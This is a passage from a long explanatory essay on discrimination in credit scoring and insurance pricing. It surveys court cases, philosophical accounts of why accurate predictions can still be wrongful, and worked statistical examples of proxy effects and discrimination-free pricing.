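- **Place of residence.** The lender had no evidence that general data about an area showed whether a particular resident could repay.
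- **Age.** A lender might be able to use it, mainly for young people. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that it could help to assess those with little credit history.

Better data might have justified the lender's use of residence, but not its use of sex. Sargeant and Magnusson blur this difference when they describe the tribunal as having excluded sex from the true process that produces defaults. A legal ban can stop a lender from using a difference between men and women, but the ban has no effect on who repays.

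The tribunal also said that assessing creditworthiness means looking at the applicant's own credit history, income and assets, not simply judging him by other people's behaviour. Taken literally, this would rule out most credit scoring. Even an applicant's income helps predict repayment only because lenders know how other people with similar incomes have behaved. But the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA says that lenders may generally use statistical methods to supplement verified information about an applicant's finances, provided the methods do not discriminate.

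FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that, even after the ruling, some lenders in Finland had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

### Exceptions for age and for risk scores

An American lender could not have used the man's sex either, but it could have used his age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids age discrimination in lending, makes an exception for statistical scoring systems. The implementing regulation requires the lender to build the system from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, test it by accepted statistical methods, and recheck it periodically. A loan officer who relies on personal judgement may consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness.

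Even a sound system may not count age against anyone aged 62 or over. Under the regulation, these applicants must get at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. Suppose, with invented figures, that our bank's data justify 10 points for applicants under 30, 30 points for those aged 45 to 61, and 25 for those aged 62 or over. The bank may give the youngest group 10 points, but it must give the oldest group 30. The law therefore lets a lender use age only if its system is accurate, and still requires it to depart from the data where this is needed to protect older applicants.

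One reason lawmakers treat age differently from sex is that, as Kokott notes, age changes naturally over a person's life and sex does not. A young borrower who loses points for age will gain them later, but a man who loses points for being male will usually go on losing them. Age also helps lenders judge people who have had little time to build up a record. Sargeant and Magnusson say the UK lets financial firms use age because it is linked to medical conditions, driving ability and loan repayment. These reasons support an exception for age, but they do not show that every use of it is fair.

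Criminal sentencing is a more surprising exception. In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A report for the judge included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

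In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant, Loomis, argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, partly because the program took sex into account. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, and the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. The court concluded that including sex made the scores more accurate, which served both the justice system and defendants. It also found no proof that the judge had given weight to sex in choosing the sentence.

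The apparent conflict with *Manhart* reflects a difference in the legal questions. Title VII, which forbids employers to discriminate by sex, does not bind a sentencing judge. Loomis relied on due process, which includes a defendant's right to a sentence based on accurate information, so accuracy counted in the tool's favour. He did not bring a constitutional equal protection claim, the more natural basis for a complaint about sex discrimination by the state.

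Such a claim might have had a better chance. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 per cent of women that age. The Court found this far too weak a basis for treating all young men differently. A risk tool would probably have stronger statistics, and it combines sex with other facts about a person, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

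The Wisconsin court also restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and reports must warn them about the tool's weaknesses. The court's reasoning would not extend to race, which COMPAS does not use as an input. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a psychologist called by the defendant's own lawyer had told a Texas jury that being Black increased the statistical likelihood that a defendant would be violent in future. The US Supreme Court ruled for the defendant without considering whether the statistic was right.

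### When a proxy counts as the characteristic itself

In all these cases, the decision-maker or the program used the protected characteristic openly. A rule that never mentions the characteristic can also be direct discrimination in the UK. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, but Britain's highest court held that its motive was irrelevant and that it had discriminated directly because of sex.

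Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain the test that British courts have drawn from this case. A proxy must correspond exactly to the characteristic, in the sense that everyone it disadvantages belongs to the protected group. If *P* = 1 for the people the proxy disadvantages and *A* = 1 for members of the group, the test is

Pr(*A* = 1 | *P* = 1) = 1.

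The reverse is not necessarily true. Most men were not between 60 and 64, but everyone in that age range who had to pay was a man.

The classification matters because direct discrimination has no general defence of justification in the UK, except for age. A bank that used an exact proxy for sex could not defend doing so by showing that the proxy predicted defaults. If the proxy is inexact, the bank may face a claim of indirect discrimination, which it can try to justify. For example, a postcode where 95 per cent of people belong to one ethnic group is not an exact proxy for ethnicity, because a model that marks down everyone there also marks down the other 5 per cent.

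EU judges have sometimes accepted less than an exact match. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct religious discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. The ban would also affect an employee with a large political badge, so a British court applying the exact test might have decided differently. But in the earlier *Jyske Finans* case, the Court of Justice refused to treat country of birth as a direct stand-in for ethnic origin, since people born in one country can have many ethnic origins.

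Weerts and colleagues propose checking a model for a variable that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, and for evidence that the model uses it to someone's disadvantage. They illustrate the first check with US census data on 48,842 people. Sex and family relationship score only 0.271 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (interchangeable), yet almost everyone recorded as a husband is male and almost everyone recorded as a wife is female. The overall score is low because other categories, such as "unmarried", are much weaker indicators of sex. A bank that checked only the overall score could miss a proxy that a court would almost certainly recognise.

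A perfect match in the data isn't always enough, either. All 23 people in the same dataset who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. But this is a tiny sample, and the decision in *Jyske Finans* makes it unlikely that a court would treat country of birth as equivalent to race.

Weerts and colleagues conclude from past cases that a proxy counts as used only if it significantly influenced the outcome. A model that contains the "husband" category but gives it almost no weight might not meet this condition.

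Combinations of variables are the hardest problem for this approach. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals someone's sex, but a person who meets both conditions must be male. A court could easily follow that reasoning, but it is much less clear how it would treat a model that infers sex from hundreds of variables and is right 98 per cent of the time. In 2025, Sargeant and Magnusson knew of no reported UK judgment on a comparable automated decision, and a strict reading of the exact test would put such a model outside direct discrimination.

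## Why might it be wrong to use a variable that predicts correctly?

A statute decided *Manhart*, but moral philosophers have proposed several explanations of why charging women more for their pensions would be wrong even if Congress had never passed it. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) calls the prospects for a single explanation that covers every case "bleak."

Three cases help to distinguish the explanations. In the first, from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner has been violent towards her. Victims of domestic violence are more likely than other women to die while the policy runs, and women who leave a violent partner are at especially high risk. In the second, an employer prefers men because women of the same age are more likely to take a career break to have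 children. In the third, a lender marks down applicants if the digits of their birth year add up to an even number, because such applicants default slightly more often, though nobody knows why. (Patterns like this usually disappear in new data, but suppose this one does not.) All three firms predict correctly, and none acts out of dislike for the people it assesses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* first defines discriminating against someone neutrally, as disadvantaging her because of a trait she has. All three firms discriminate in this sense. Some philosophers count only *socially salient* traits, such as race, sex and religion, which affect how people treat each other in many areas of life. Neither definition settles whether the discrimination is wrong. "Wrong" here means that there is a moral reason against it, which stronger reasons might outweigh.

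### Treating people as individuals

A woman whom the employer rejects might complain that it judged her by what other women do. She would argue that people have a right to be judged on their own qualities, and that the employer wronged her by relying on a statistic about women that does not describe her own qualities.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied to this kind of complaint in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that assessments that look individual also rest on generalisations. An employer trusts interviews and references because people who did well on them in the past mostly turned out to be good workers. A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and infers how she will drive for years. If it were wrong in itself to judge one person by what others have done, employers could not even ask about experience, so the complaint would rule out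 too much.

Schauer did not conclude that every accurate generalisation is acceptable. He thought that people tend to give race and sex more weight than the evidence supports. He also discussed *Reed v. Reed* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) quotes Schauer as writing that if men were better trained in business in 1970, the reason was surely that generations of women "had been steered away" from it. This objection rests on the history behind one generalisation, so it does not apply to generalising as a whole.

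A neutral analysis already satisfies a weaker version of the complaint, under which decision-makers need only use the best evidence they can reasonably get about each person, since it uses every variable that helps it predict. If Amy's insurer collected more facts about her, it might well charge her even more.

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson (2013) offers a different reply in *Treating People as Individuals*. He accepts that we have to generalise, and argues that treating someone as an individual means respecting her autonomy. A decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and should not treat her future choices as if her group had already made them. The employer fails the second requirement because it treats a choice that is the woman's to make as settled by her sex. Amy's case is different because the danger to her comes from her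 partner's choices. The lender could probably meet both requirements if it gave reasonable weight to each applicant's payment history and only a minor role to birth year. Eidelson's reply answers Schauer, but it only restricts how a decision-maker uses a variable and does not prohibit any variable.

### Disrespectful reasons and demeaning acts

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues that discrimination can be wrong because of how the decision-maker thinks. Because everyone's interests matter equally, to respect a person we must try to find out what her interests are and give them as much weight as anyone else's. Someone who discounts a woman's interests because of her sex fails to do this, and so wrongs her even if she never suffers for it.

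An older version of this account, by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, required the person who discriminates to believe falsely that the victim has lower moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Suppose that animals matter as much as people, and that two researchers perform painful experiments on them. One falsely believes that animals matter less, while the other knows that they matter equally. The second researcher is hardly more respectful. On Eidelson's account, both fail to show respect because neither gives the animals' interests their proper weight.

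The employer could say that it cares as much about women's careers as men's and would also reject a man who was just as likely to take a long break. If that were true, it would be hard to find any disrespect. But if it readily hires men who will probably leave for a competitor within two years, it treats the same cost as more serious when a woman causes it. The insurer has a better defence, because it charges more for every known risk. *Abusing Discrimination*, a defence of such pricing from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that insurers "don't assign blame" when they raise a victim's premium. The lender does not seem to discount anyone's interests either.

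Critics doubt that a decision-maker's thoughts can make a decision wrong. Two employers might use the same model and reject the same women, one out of contempt and the other after careful thought, and the women would lose the same jobs. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whether an act is permissible does not usually depend on the reasons behind it. Alexander came to think that this defeats the disrespect account, and that contempt shows only that the first employer has a bad character. Scanlon himself makes an exception for discrimination. Predictive models make the disrespect account harder to defend, because a model has no attitudes and the people who built it may never have thought about women at all. The philosopher Sophia Moreau replies that not thinking about them can itself be disrespectful, as a form of negligence.

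Hellman avoids the problem by looking at what an act expresses in public. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argued roughly as follows:

1. All people have equal moral worth, so it is wrong to demean them, that is, to treat them as lesser.
2. Because of a society's history, disadvantaging people for some traits, such as race or sex, can express that they are lesser, whatever the decision-maker intends.
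3. Such an act demeans people when the decision-maker has power over them.
4. So it is wrong for someone with such power to disadvantage people in this way, even if the trait predicts correctly.

The employer's policy is a clear example. Employers long kept women out of good jobs on the ground that women belonged at home with children. A policy based on expected career breaks expresses the same idea even if the figures are right, whereas using the digits of a birth year does not express any such idea. Amy's case is less clear, because people who have suffered violence are not a group recognised as having low status, and Hellman explains her case differently.

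Moreau objects that people can demean their equals. A male student can demean a woman by keeping her out of a study group because of her sex, even though he has no more power than she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a more basic objection with a tourist who unknowingly uses a local slur. If nobody is hurt and the tourist could not have known better, it is hard to see what was wrong. This suggests that social meaning matters only because of the harm it does or the attitudes behind it. Hellman's defenders can answer that some harms depend on the meaning. A woman who loses a job loses the same salary whether the employer tossed a coin or rejected her for her sex, but in the second case she also learns what role the employer thinks women should have.

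### Harm and unequal standing

If only effects matter, we may not need to interpret messages. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Lippert-Rasmussen defended a harm-based account, on which it is wrong to harm people without good reason, and worse if they are already badly off through no fault of their own. Discrimination often harms people in this way, because a person who faces it from one employer usually faces it from others, and the small disadvantages add up. On this account, these effects make discrimination wrong, whether or not the prediction is accurate.

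Amy is already badly off and now has to pay more. The women the employer rejects face the same policy elsewhere, so each rejection adds to a larger disadvantage. The lender's refusals also hurt applicants, but those applicants have little else in common and are no worse off than other people. If every lender in the country found the same pattern, though, people born in the wrong years would have trouble borrowing anywhere and would eventually become a disadvantaged group.

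An individual employer can object that its own decisions make almost no difference to women's position in society. Slavny and Parr's *Harmless Discrimination* (2015) discusses a second objection, that some discrimination seems wrong without being harmful. Suppose a man fires a woman because he dislikes women, but she never learns why and soon finds a better job. Defenders of the harm account can say that he has a bad character but did nothing impermissible, or that he broke a rule against discrimination that does more good if people follow it without exceptions. In the second reply, harm still justifies the rule, but an act that breaks the rule can be wrong without causing harm.

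Moreau does not choose between effects and attitudes. In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), she starts from the premise that everyone has a right to be treated as an equal. She argues that discrimination can violate this right in three ways, each of which is enough to make it wrong:

- It can *subordinate* a group, giving its members less power and credibility than others and treating their needs as abnormal. Our employer does this if it designs its jobs for people who never take a break and then finds women unsuitable.
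- It can deny someone *deliberative freedom*, the freedom to make choices about her life without constantly having to count a trait as a cost. A woman who knows about the employer's policy has to plan her career around it, even if she doesn't want children.
- It can deny someone a *basic good*, something she needs in order to be a full member of society and for others to see her as one.

Deliberative freedom also helps explain Amy's case. Doctors began to record suspicious injuries so that victims would have evidence and get help. Morrison writes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that some American insurers then used such records to deny victims all forms of insurance, which left battered women in an "irresolvable dilemma." A woman in this position must weigh her safety against her insurance each time she thinks of seeing a doctor.

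The lender probably does not subordinate anyone, and few people would plan their lives around the digits of their birth year. But if the loan is an applicant's only way to get a home, Moreau's third reason might still apply. Critics, including Hellman, suspect that the three reasons amount to one, because lacking a good or having to think constantly about a trait seems to wrong people mainly when they belong to a subordinated group.

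### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman's explanation of Amy's case is that the insurer *compounds* an injustice. Her argument has four steps:

1. Someone has wronged a person.
2. A decision-maker takes this wrong, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision about her.
3. The decision makes the harm of the original wrong greater or more lasting.
4. The decision-maker is then partly responsible for the additional harm, which is a moral reason against the decision.

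Hellman distinguishes two ways injustice can affect data. If managers underrate women in performance reviews, the data are false, and more accurate data would solve the problem. But if employers have paid someone less because of his race, the record of his low income is accurate, and a more accurate model will use it more effectively.

Hellman thinks the reason against charging Amy more outweighs the insurer's need to cover its costs. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of customers are victims of domestic violence and that each costs the insurer three times as much as other customers. A single price for everyone would then be 4 per cent higher than the price the others would otherwise pay. That is a small increase, but a competitor that charged victims more could offer everyone else the lower price and win their business. Hellman therefore thinks that insurers may need a law to let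 them do the right thing.

In other cases the reason is weaker. Hellman imagines Aliyah, who lacks skills that employers want because the state underfunded her school. An employer has a reason to disregard this lack of skills, but it may be decisive only if Aliyah is almost as qualified as her competitors. Similarly, a person may leave a violent partner who was himself a victim of abuse, although leaving adds to the harm he has suffered.

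Whether the argument applies to career breaks depends on why women take them. If they do so because employers pay women less, so that couples lose less money when the woman stays at home, the employer compounds an injustice. If a particular woman wants to spend time with her children, there may be no injustice to compound. The employer seldom knows which is true, and Hellman says it should act on the best evidence it has. Her argument does not apply to the lender's pattern, because no injustice caused it. She leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding bad luck, as when a parole board holds it against a prisoner that he grew up in a criminal family.

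Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines that a state refuses a prisoner early release because of a personality test that measures his propensity for violence. The prisoner would have scored better if nobody had abused him as a child. The state cares about his personality and would use the test even in a world without child abuse, so Eidelson thinks it owes him only what it owes other prisoners who are equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for their situation. He also imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. She has suffered little racial injustice that the decision could compound, yet the decision seems just as troubling. He suggests that such cases bother us because the decision-maker seems comfortable with an injustice and willing to benefit from it.

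Eidelson's own main objection to accurate selection concerns *patterned inequality*, meaning inequality along lines such as race or sex. Such patterns reinforce themselves. If employers expect women to leave, they have less reason to train them, and women who expect to be passed over have less reason to invest in their careers. Both groups may be acting rationally. The pattern would do this damage even if it had arisen innocently, and even if employers could know for certain who would do the job best. However, the objection depends on what happens when the criteria change. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the pattern might get worse, and he would then prefer the stricter criteria.

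Eidelson's criticism is more convincing about Aliyah's skills than about Amy's premium. An employer wants skilled workers whatever the history of the schools, but Amy's insurer uses the violence itself as its variable. Amy also has no personal complaint based on patterned inequality, since it concerns society as a whole. Eidelson can say that the insurer makes a badly-off person worse off and seems to accept what happened to her. Hellman replied that using the violence against her is a further wrong, and that their intuitions may simply differ.

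### When is a correlate as bad as the trait itself?

If it is wrong for our bank to use race, is it also wrong to use postcode, which correlates with race? *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that a programmer who wants to remove every proxy for race must first know what counts as one, which is "far from obvious." Johnson calls this the *hard proxy problem*. Hellman (2025) compares three answers in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*.

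The first is the statistical test that Prince and Schwarcz applied to the life insurer's Facebook group. It checks whether a variable predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the forbidden trait. Postcode does not meet this condition, because it also reflects income and wealth and would still help to predict repayment if the bank knew everyone's race.

Johnson thinks a variable is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against their group, even if it doesn't correlate with the group today. Postcode plausibly qualifies in a city with a history of segregation, but the Facebook group probably doesn't, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's support even if nobody had discriminated against them.

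A third answer is that using a variable is wrong if the intention is to disadvantage a group. Massachusetts once gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when 97.7 per cent of veterans were men. In 1979, the US Supreme Court ruled that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference *because of* its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. By this test, a predictive model would almost never count as using a proxy, because usually nobody designs it to exclude a group.

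Hellman thinks that people really use the word "proxy" in all three ways, and that asking what a proxy is can't tell us which to choose. We should ask when to treat a variable as if it were the forbidden trait, with the same heavy burden of justification. The answer depends on why the trait is protected and on what it means to disadvantage someone "because of" it. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects racism but, without noticing, reads a Black applicant's file less favourably. Race *causes* his decision, though it is not one of his *reasons*. If only reasons matter, Jack did not discriminate by race, and neither does a model that nobody intended to target a group.

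Hellman herself thinks that causes are enough and that race and sex are protected because using them tends to demean people. She therefore treats a variable as a proxy if the forbidden trait helps cause the outcome through it and using the variable expresses much the same thing as using the trait. A hiring program that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, uses a proxy for sex. Postcode is a less clear case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because people know that lenders have historically excluded Black neighbourhoods.

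Her test is less helpful for a model that infers sex from hundreds of obscure variables. None of them means anything to the public on its own, so using them may not demean anyone, even if the model rejects the same women as a program that looks for Wellesley. Someone who objects to that result would have to appeal to harm, past injustice or patterned inequality.

### What the accounts imply for rules

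A regulator who accepted one of these accounts could forbid certain variables, limit differences in results between groups, or do neither. The table gives the rule that best fits each account.

| Account | Ban on a variable? | Limit on results? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating people as individuals | No, but decision-makers must give weight to a person's own choices | No |
| Disrespect | Only where people use it to discount someone's interests | Only where they ignore the effects on a group |
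| Demeaning treatment | Yes, for traits such as race and sex, and for proxies with a similar meaning | Seldom |
| Harm | Only if the ban reduces harm | Yes, to protect people who are already badly off |
| Unequal standing | Yes, if using it subordinates people or restricts their freedom | Yes, for the same reasons and where people lose basic goods |
| Compounding injustice | Yes, if it records a wrong and no stronger reason supports its use | Yes, where past injustice explains the gap and the practice lacks a strong enough justification |
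| Patterned inequality | Only if the ban weakens the pattern | Yes |

None of the accounts gives a firm reason to ban the digits of a birth year. If the lender's use of them still seems wrong, that is most likely because applicants deserve a reason they can understand, not because the lender is discriminating.

The law does not follow any one account, and it sometimes permits conduct that is wrong under several of them. By a 2015 count that Hellman cites, 42 American states had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence, so an insurer in one of the others could have charged Amy more without breaking such a law. Eidelson accepts that anti-discrimination law will not protect some people whom decision-makers have wronged, because protecting them would not reduce patterned inequality.

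The law also forbids practices that are hard to condemn on most of these accounts. EU insurers may not charge young men more than young women for car insurance, even if young men have more accidents. Higher premiums for young men do not demean them, add to an old injustice or keep a badly-off group down. A careful young driver could object that the insurer ignores how he drives, but the insurer could meet that objection by recording his driving and still using sex as one variable among many. The best defence of the ban is probably that a rule protecting both sexes is easier to apply and to support than one protecting only women.

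US university admissions are a current example of the same conflict. Suppose a university favours applicants whose parents did not go to college, partly because this will bring in more Black and Latino students. Hellman does not regard this as using a proxy for race in the moral sense, because favouring such applicants does not express what a racial preference would. In July 2025, the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, told universities and other recipients of federal money that it is illegal to adopt a neutral criterion that functions as a proxy in order to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic.

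## What happens when the forbidden variable is removed?

A bank that is forbidden to use sex or ethnicity can delete that column from its files and train its model on the rest. Two applicants whose files are otherwise identical then get the same score, but the model can still use differences between the groups through proxies among the remaining variables.

### How the model recovers the information

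Suppose the bank keeps only one permitted variable. *X* is 1 if an applicant has been in her current job for less than a year and 0 if she has been there longer, and half of all applicants have each value. The bank predicts the risk of default, which is one minus the chance of repayment. Let *μ*(*x*, *a*) be the default rate among past borrowers with *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*, with these invented values:

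| | *A* = 0 | *A* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 (longer in the job) | 10% | 20% |
| *X* = 1 (new to the job) | 20% | 30% |

Being new to a job adds 10 percentage points to the risk in both groups. Belonging to the group with *A* = 1 also adds 10 points, whatever the value of *X*. That group makes up 20 per cent of the applicants with *X* = 0 and 80 per cent of those with *X* = 1.

If the bank deletes *A*, the model gives everyone with the same *X* their average default rate:

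- For *X* = 0: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%
- For *X* = 1: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 30% = 28%

These scores are 16 points apart, although *X* itself accounts for only 10. The other 6 points come from *A*. The share of people with *A* = 1 is 60 percentage points higher at *X* = 1 than at *X* = 0, and 60 per cent of the 10-point difference between the groups is 6. The model produces this gap without inferring anyone's group, because the averages it fits depend on the mix of groups at each value of *X*.

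Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give the general formula. For a characteristic with separate categories, it is

*μ*(*x*) = Σₐ *μ*(*x*, *a*) *P*(*a* | *x*),

where *P*(*a* | *x*) is the share of people with *A* = *a* among those whose files contain *x*. If that share changes with *x*, the model's score reflects the change. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias: when a regression leaves out a relevant variable, the variables correlated with it absorb some of its effect. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, treat proxy discrimination as a special case.

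A real lender has hundreds of variables, which together can reveal much more about *A* than any one of them does alone. In the example, *X* = 1 is four times as common among people with *A* = 1 as among the others. The groups are the same size, so learning that *X* = 1 moves the odds that someone has *A* = 1 from even to 4 to 1. Suppose that three variables are each this informative and are unrelated to one another within each group. If all three point to *A* = 1, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 per cent. A flexible model will use such combinations to the extent that they help predict default.

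### Deleting the proxies too

The bank could respond by deleting *X* as well. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of 35 people connected with US financial services, found that lenders commonly screen their variables in this way. One participant described red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit. Most participants said their main remedy when a finished model produced a disparity was to drop one variable at a time and retrain.

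Dropping variables one at a time works poorly when several of them carry the same information. If the bank deletes one of the three variables above, the odds only fall to 16 to 1, and the remaining two still indicate *A* = 1 with a probability of 94 per cent. To remove the information about *A*, the bank would have to delete many variables and lose the other information they contain. In the simple example, deleting *X* removes the 6 points that came from *A* but also the 10 that did not. The bank then has to give everyone a score of 20 per cent, so it treats people who are new to their jobs like people who have been in them for years, although the new ones default more often in both groups.

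Lindholm and colleagues point out another problem with allowing only variables that are unrelated to the protected characteristic. Whether a variable is related to it can depend on a company's customers. They imagine two insurers that want to use the same risk factor, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic among the first insurer's customers and none among the second's. A strict rule would forbid the first insurer to use the factor but allow its competitor to, even though it predicts claims equally well for both.

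European Commission guidance on sex in insurance does not go that far. According to *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), insurers may still use a true risk factor that happens to correlate with sex, but not a variable that correlates with sex and has no effect on claims. This rule is easy to apply when a variable is clearly of one kind or the other, but many variables, like *X* in the example, predict risk partly in their own right and partly because they correlate with the forbidden variable.

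Some researchers therefore try to change a proxy and keep the useful part. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents algorithms that detect and remove a trained model's use of proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes adjusting the variable before training. Sharma, who works at the American lender Upstart, gives the example of the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict repayment, but when very long also shows that the person is not young. A lender could cap the variable at, say, 15 years, which would hide the ages of the oldest borrowers and still distinguish new borrowers from experienced ones.

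To decide which variables need adjusting, Sharma looks for any range of values that is unusually common among members of a group compared with everyone else. The required ratio is the same for every group, and Sharma uses it to calculate a separate cut-off for each group, which is the share of people in the range who must belong to it. A single cut-off for all groups would hardly ever protect small minorities. With a cut-off of 95 per cent, the values would have to be 19 times as common among members as among others for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common for a group that makes up 3 per cent.

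In tests on artificial and public data, adjusting the variables made them reveal less about group membership and still gave better predictions than deleting them. But the method only limits how much each variable reveals on its own, so the model could still combine several harmless-looking variables to infer group membership, as in the calculation with odds of 64 to 1.

### Removing only the part that comes from *A*

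Another method keeps *X* unchanged and corrects the score. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed such a method for models that set prices or determine eligibility. They wanted to eliminate proxy effects and still predict better than a model that omits every contentious variable. Lindholm and colleagues developed the idea for insurance and call the result a discrimination-free price.

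The unaware model goes wrong because it weights the two groups differently at different values of *X*. The correction uses the same weights for everyone, usually each group's share of all applicants:

*h*(*x*) = Σₐ *μ*(*x*, *a*) *P*(*a*)

The only change from the earlier formula is that *P*(*a*) replaces *P*(*a* | *x*). To apply it, the bank first trains an aware model on past borrowers whose group it knows. For each new applicant, it calculates the score she would get as a member of each group and takes the weighted average. It doesn't need to know which group she belongs to. Half of all applicants in the example have *A* = 1, so the scores are:

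- For *X* = 0: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%
- For *X* = 1: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 30% = 25%

The gap is now 10 points, the amount that *X* accounts for within each group. The next table compares the bank's options. Its last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between a person's score and the true default rate for people with the same *X* and *A*.

| Model | Score if *X* = 0 | Score if *X* = 1 | Average score, *A* = 0 | Average score, *A* = 1 | Typical error |
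|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 10% or 20% | 20% or 30% | 12% | 28% | 0 points |
| Unaware | 12% | 28% | 15.2% | 24.8% | 4 points |
| Corrected | 15% | 25% | 17% | 23% | 5 points |
| *X* deleted too | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8.9 points |

In this example, the correction reduces accuracy much less than deleting *X* does. But it does not help everyone in the disadvantaged group. For a person with *A* = 1 who has been in her job for years, the score rises from 12 to 15 per cent, while for a person with *A* = 0 who has just changed jobs, it falls from 28 to 25 per cent. The correction stops the bank from treating a new job as a sign of group membership, which helps everyone with a new job, whatever their group.

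The corrected scores are also no longer the best estimates the bank could make from *X*. Of the applicants with *X* = 0, 12 per cent default, but the corrected score is 15 per cent. A competitor using the uncorrected model could offer these applicants a better price and attract them away. Lindholm and colleagues list such effects among the questions that still need study.

Sometimes the corrected scores do not even give the right total. Suppose that people with *X* = 1 and *A* = 1 default at a rate of 40 per cent, not 30. The true average for all applicants is then 24 per cent, but the corrected scores average only 22.5 per cent, so the bank would underestimate its losses. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that a company may choose other weights to avoid this bias. Here, a weight of 60 per cent on *A* = 1 would give the right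 total.

### What the correction needs

The bank needs to know the group of each past borrower, though not of a new applicant, and it needs enough past borrowers from both groups at each value of *X*. In the US census data that Weerts and colleagues examined, almost everyone recorded as a husband was male. A lender with similar files could hardly estimate the default rate for women recorded as husbands, which the formula requires.

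Many lenders have no record of their customers' race. *The Fair Lending Model* reports that American lenders are wary of collecting it and often estimate it from surnames and addresses for testing. Errors in these estimates can make the correction much weaker. Suppose our bank's record of *A* is wrong for one in five borrowers, chosen at random. The same formula then gives scores of about 12.8 and 27.2 per cent. The gap is 14.4 points, so the correction has removed only about a quarter of the 6 points that came from *A*. The errors make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the rest of *A*'s effect is again attributed to *X*.

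Privacy rules create a similar problem. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the correction to data in which the protected characteristic has been deliberately obscured. In its experiments with simulated data where smoking was related to sex, a premium that ignored sex still discriminated through smoking.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest the law could require companies to collect data on protected characteristics and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables. Many American lenders would currently be afraid to do so. People in the industry told interviewers they did not think they could use demographic data to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Whether the law forbids this is disputed.

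### Looking for the effect in insurance prices

An auditor can look for the same effect in a company's prices without seeing its model. She estimates how strongly prices rise with some measure of risk, then adds the protected characteristic to the regression and checks whether the estimate changes. In the lending example, the estimated effect of *X* would fall from 16 points to 10, or by 37.5 per cent.

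Huang and Hooker analysed car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, at addresses in 923 postcodes. The average quote was $482 in postcodes where at least half the residents were not white and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5 per cent. The average cost of claims per insured vehicle differed by only 11.6 per cent.

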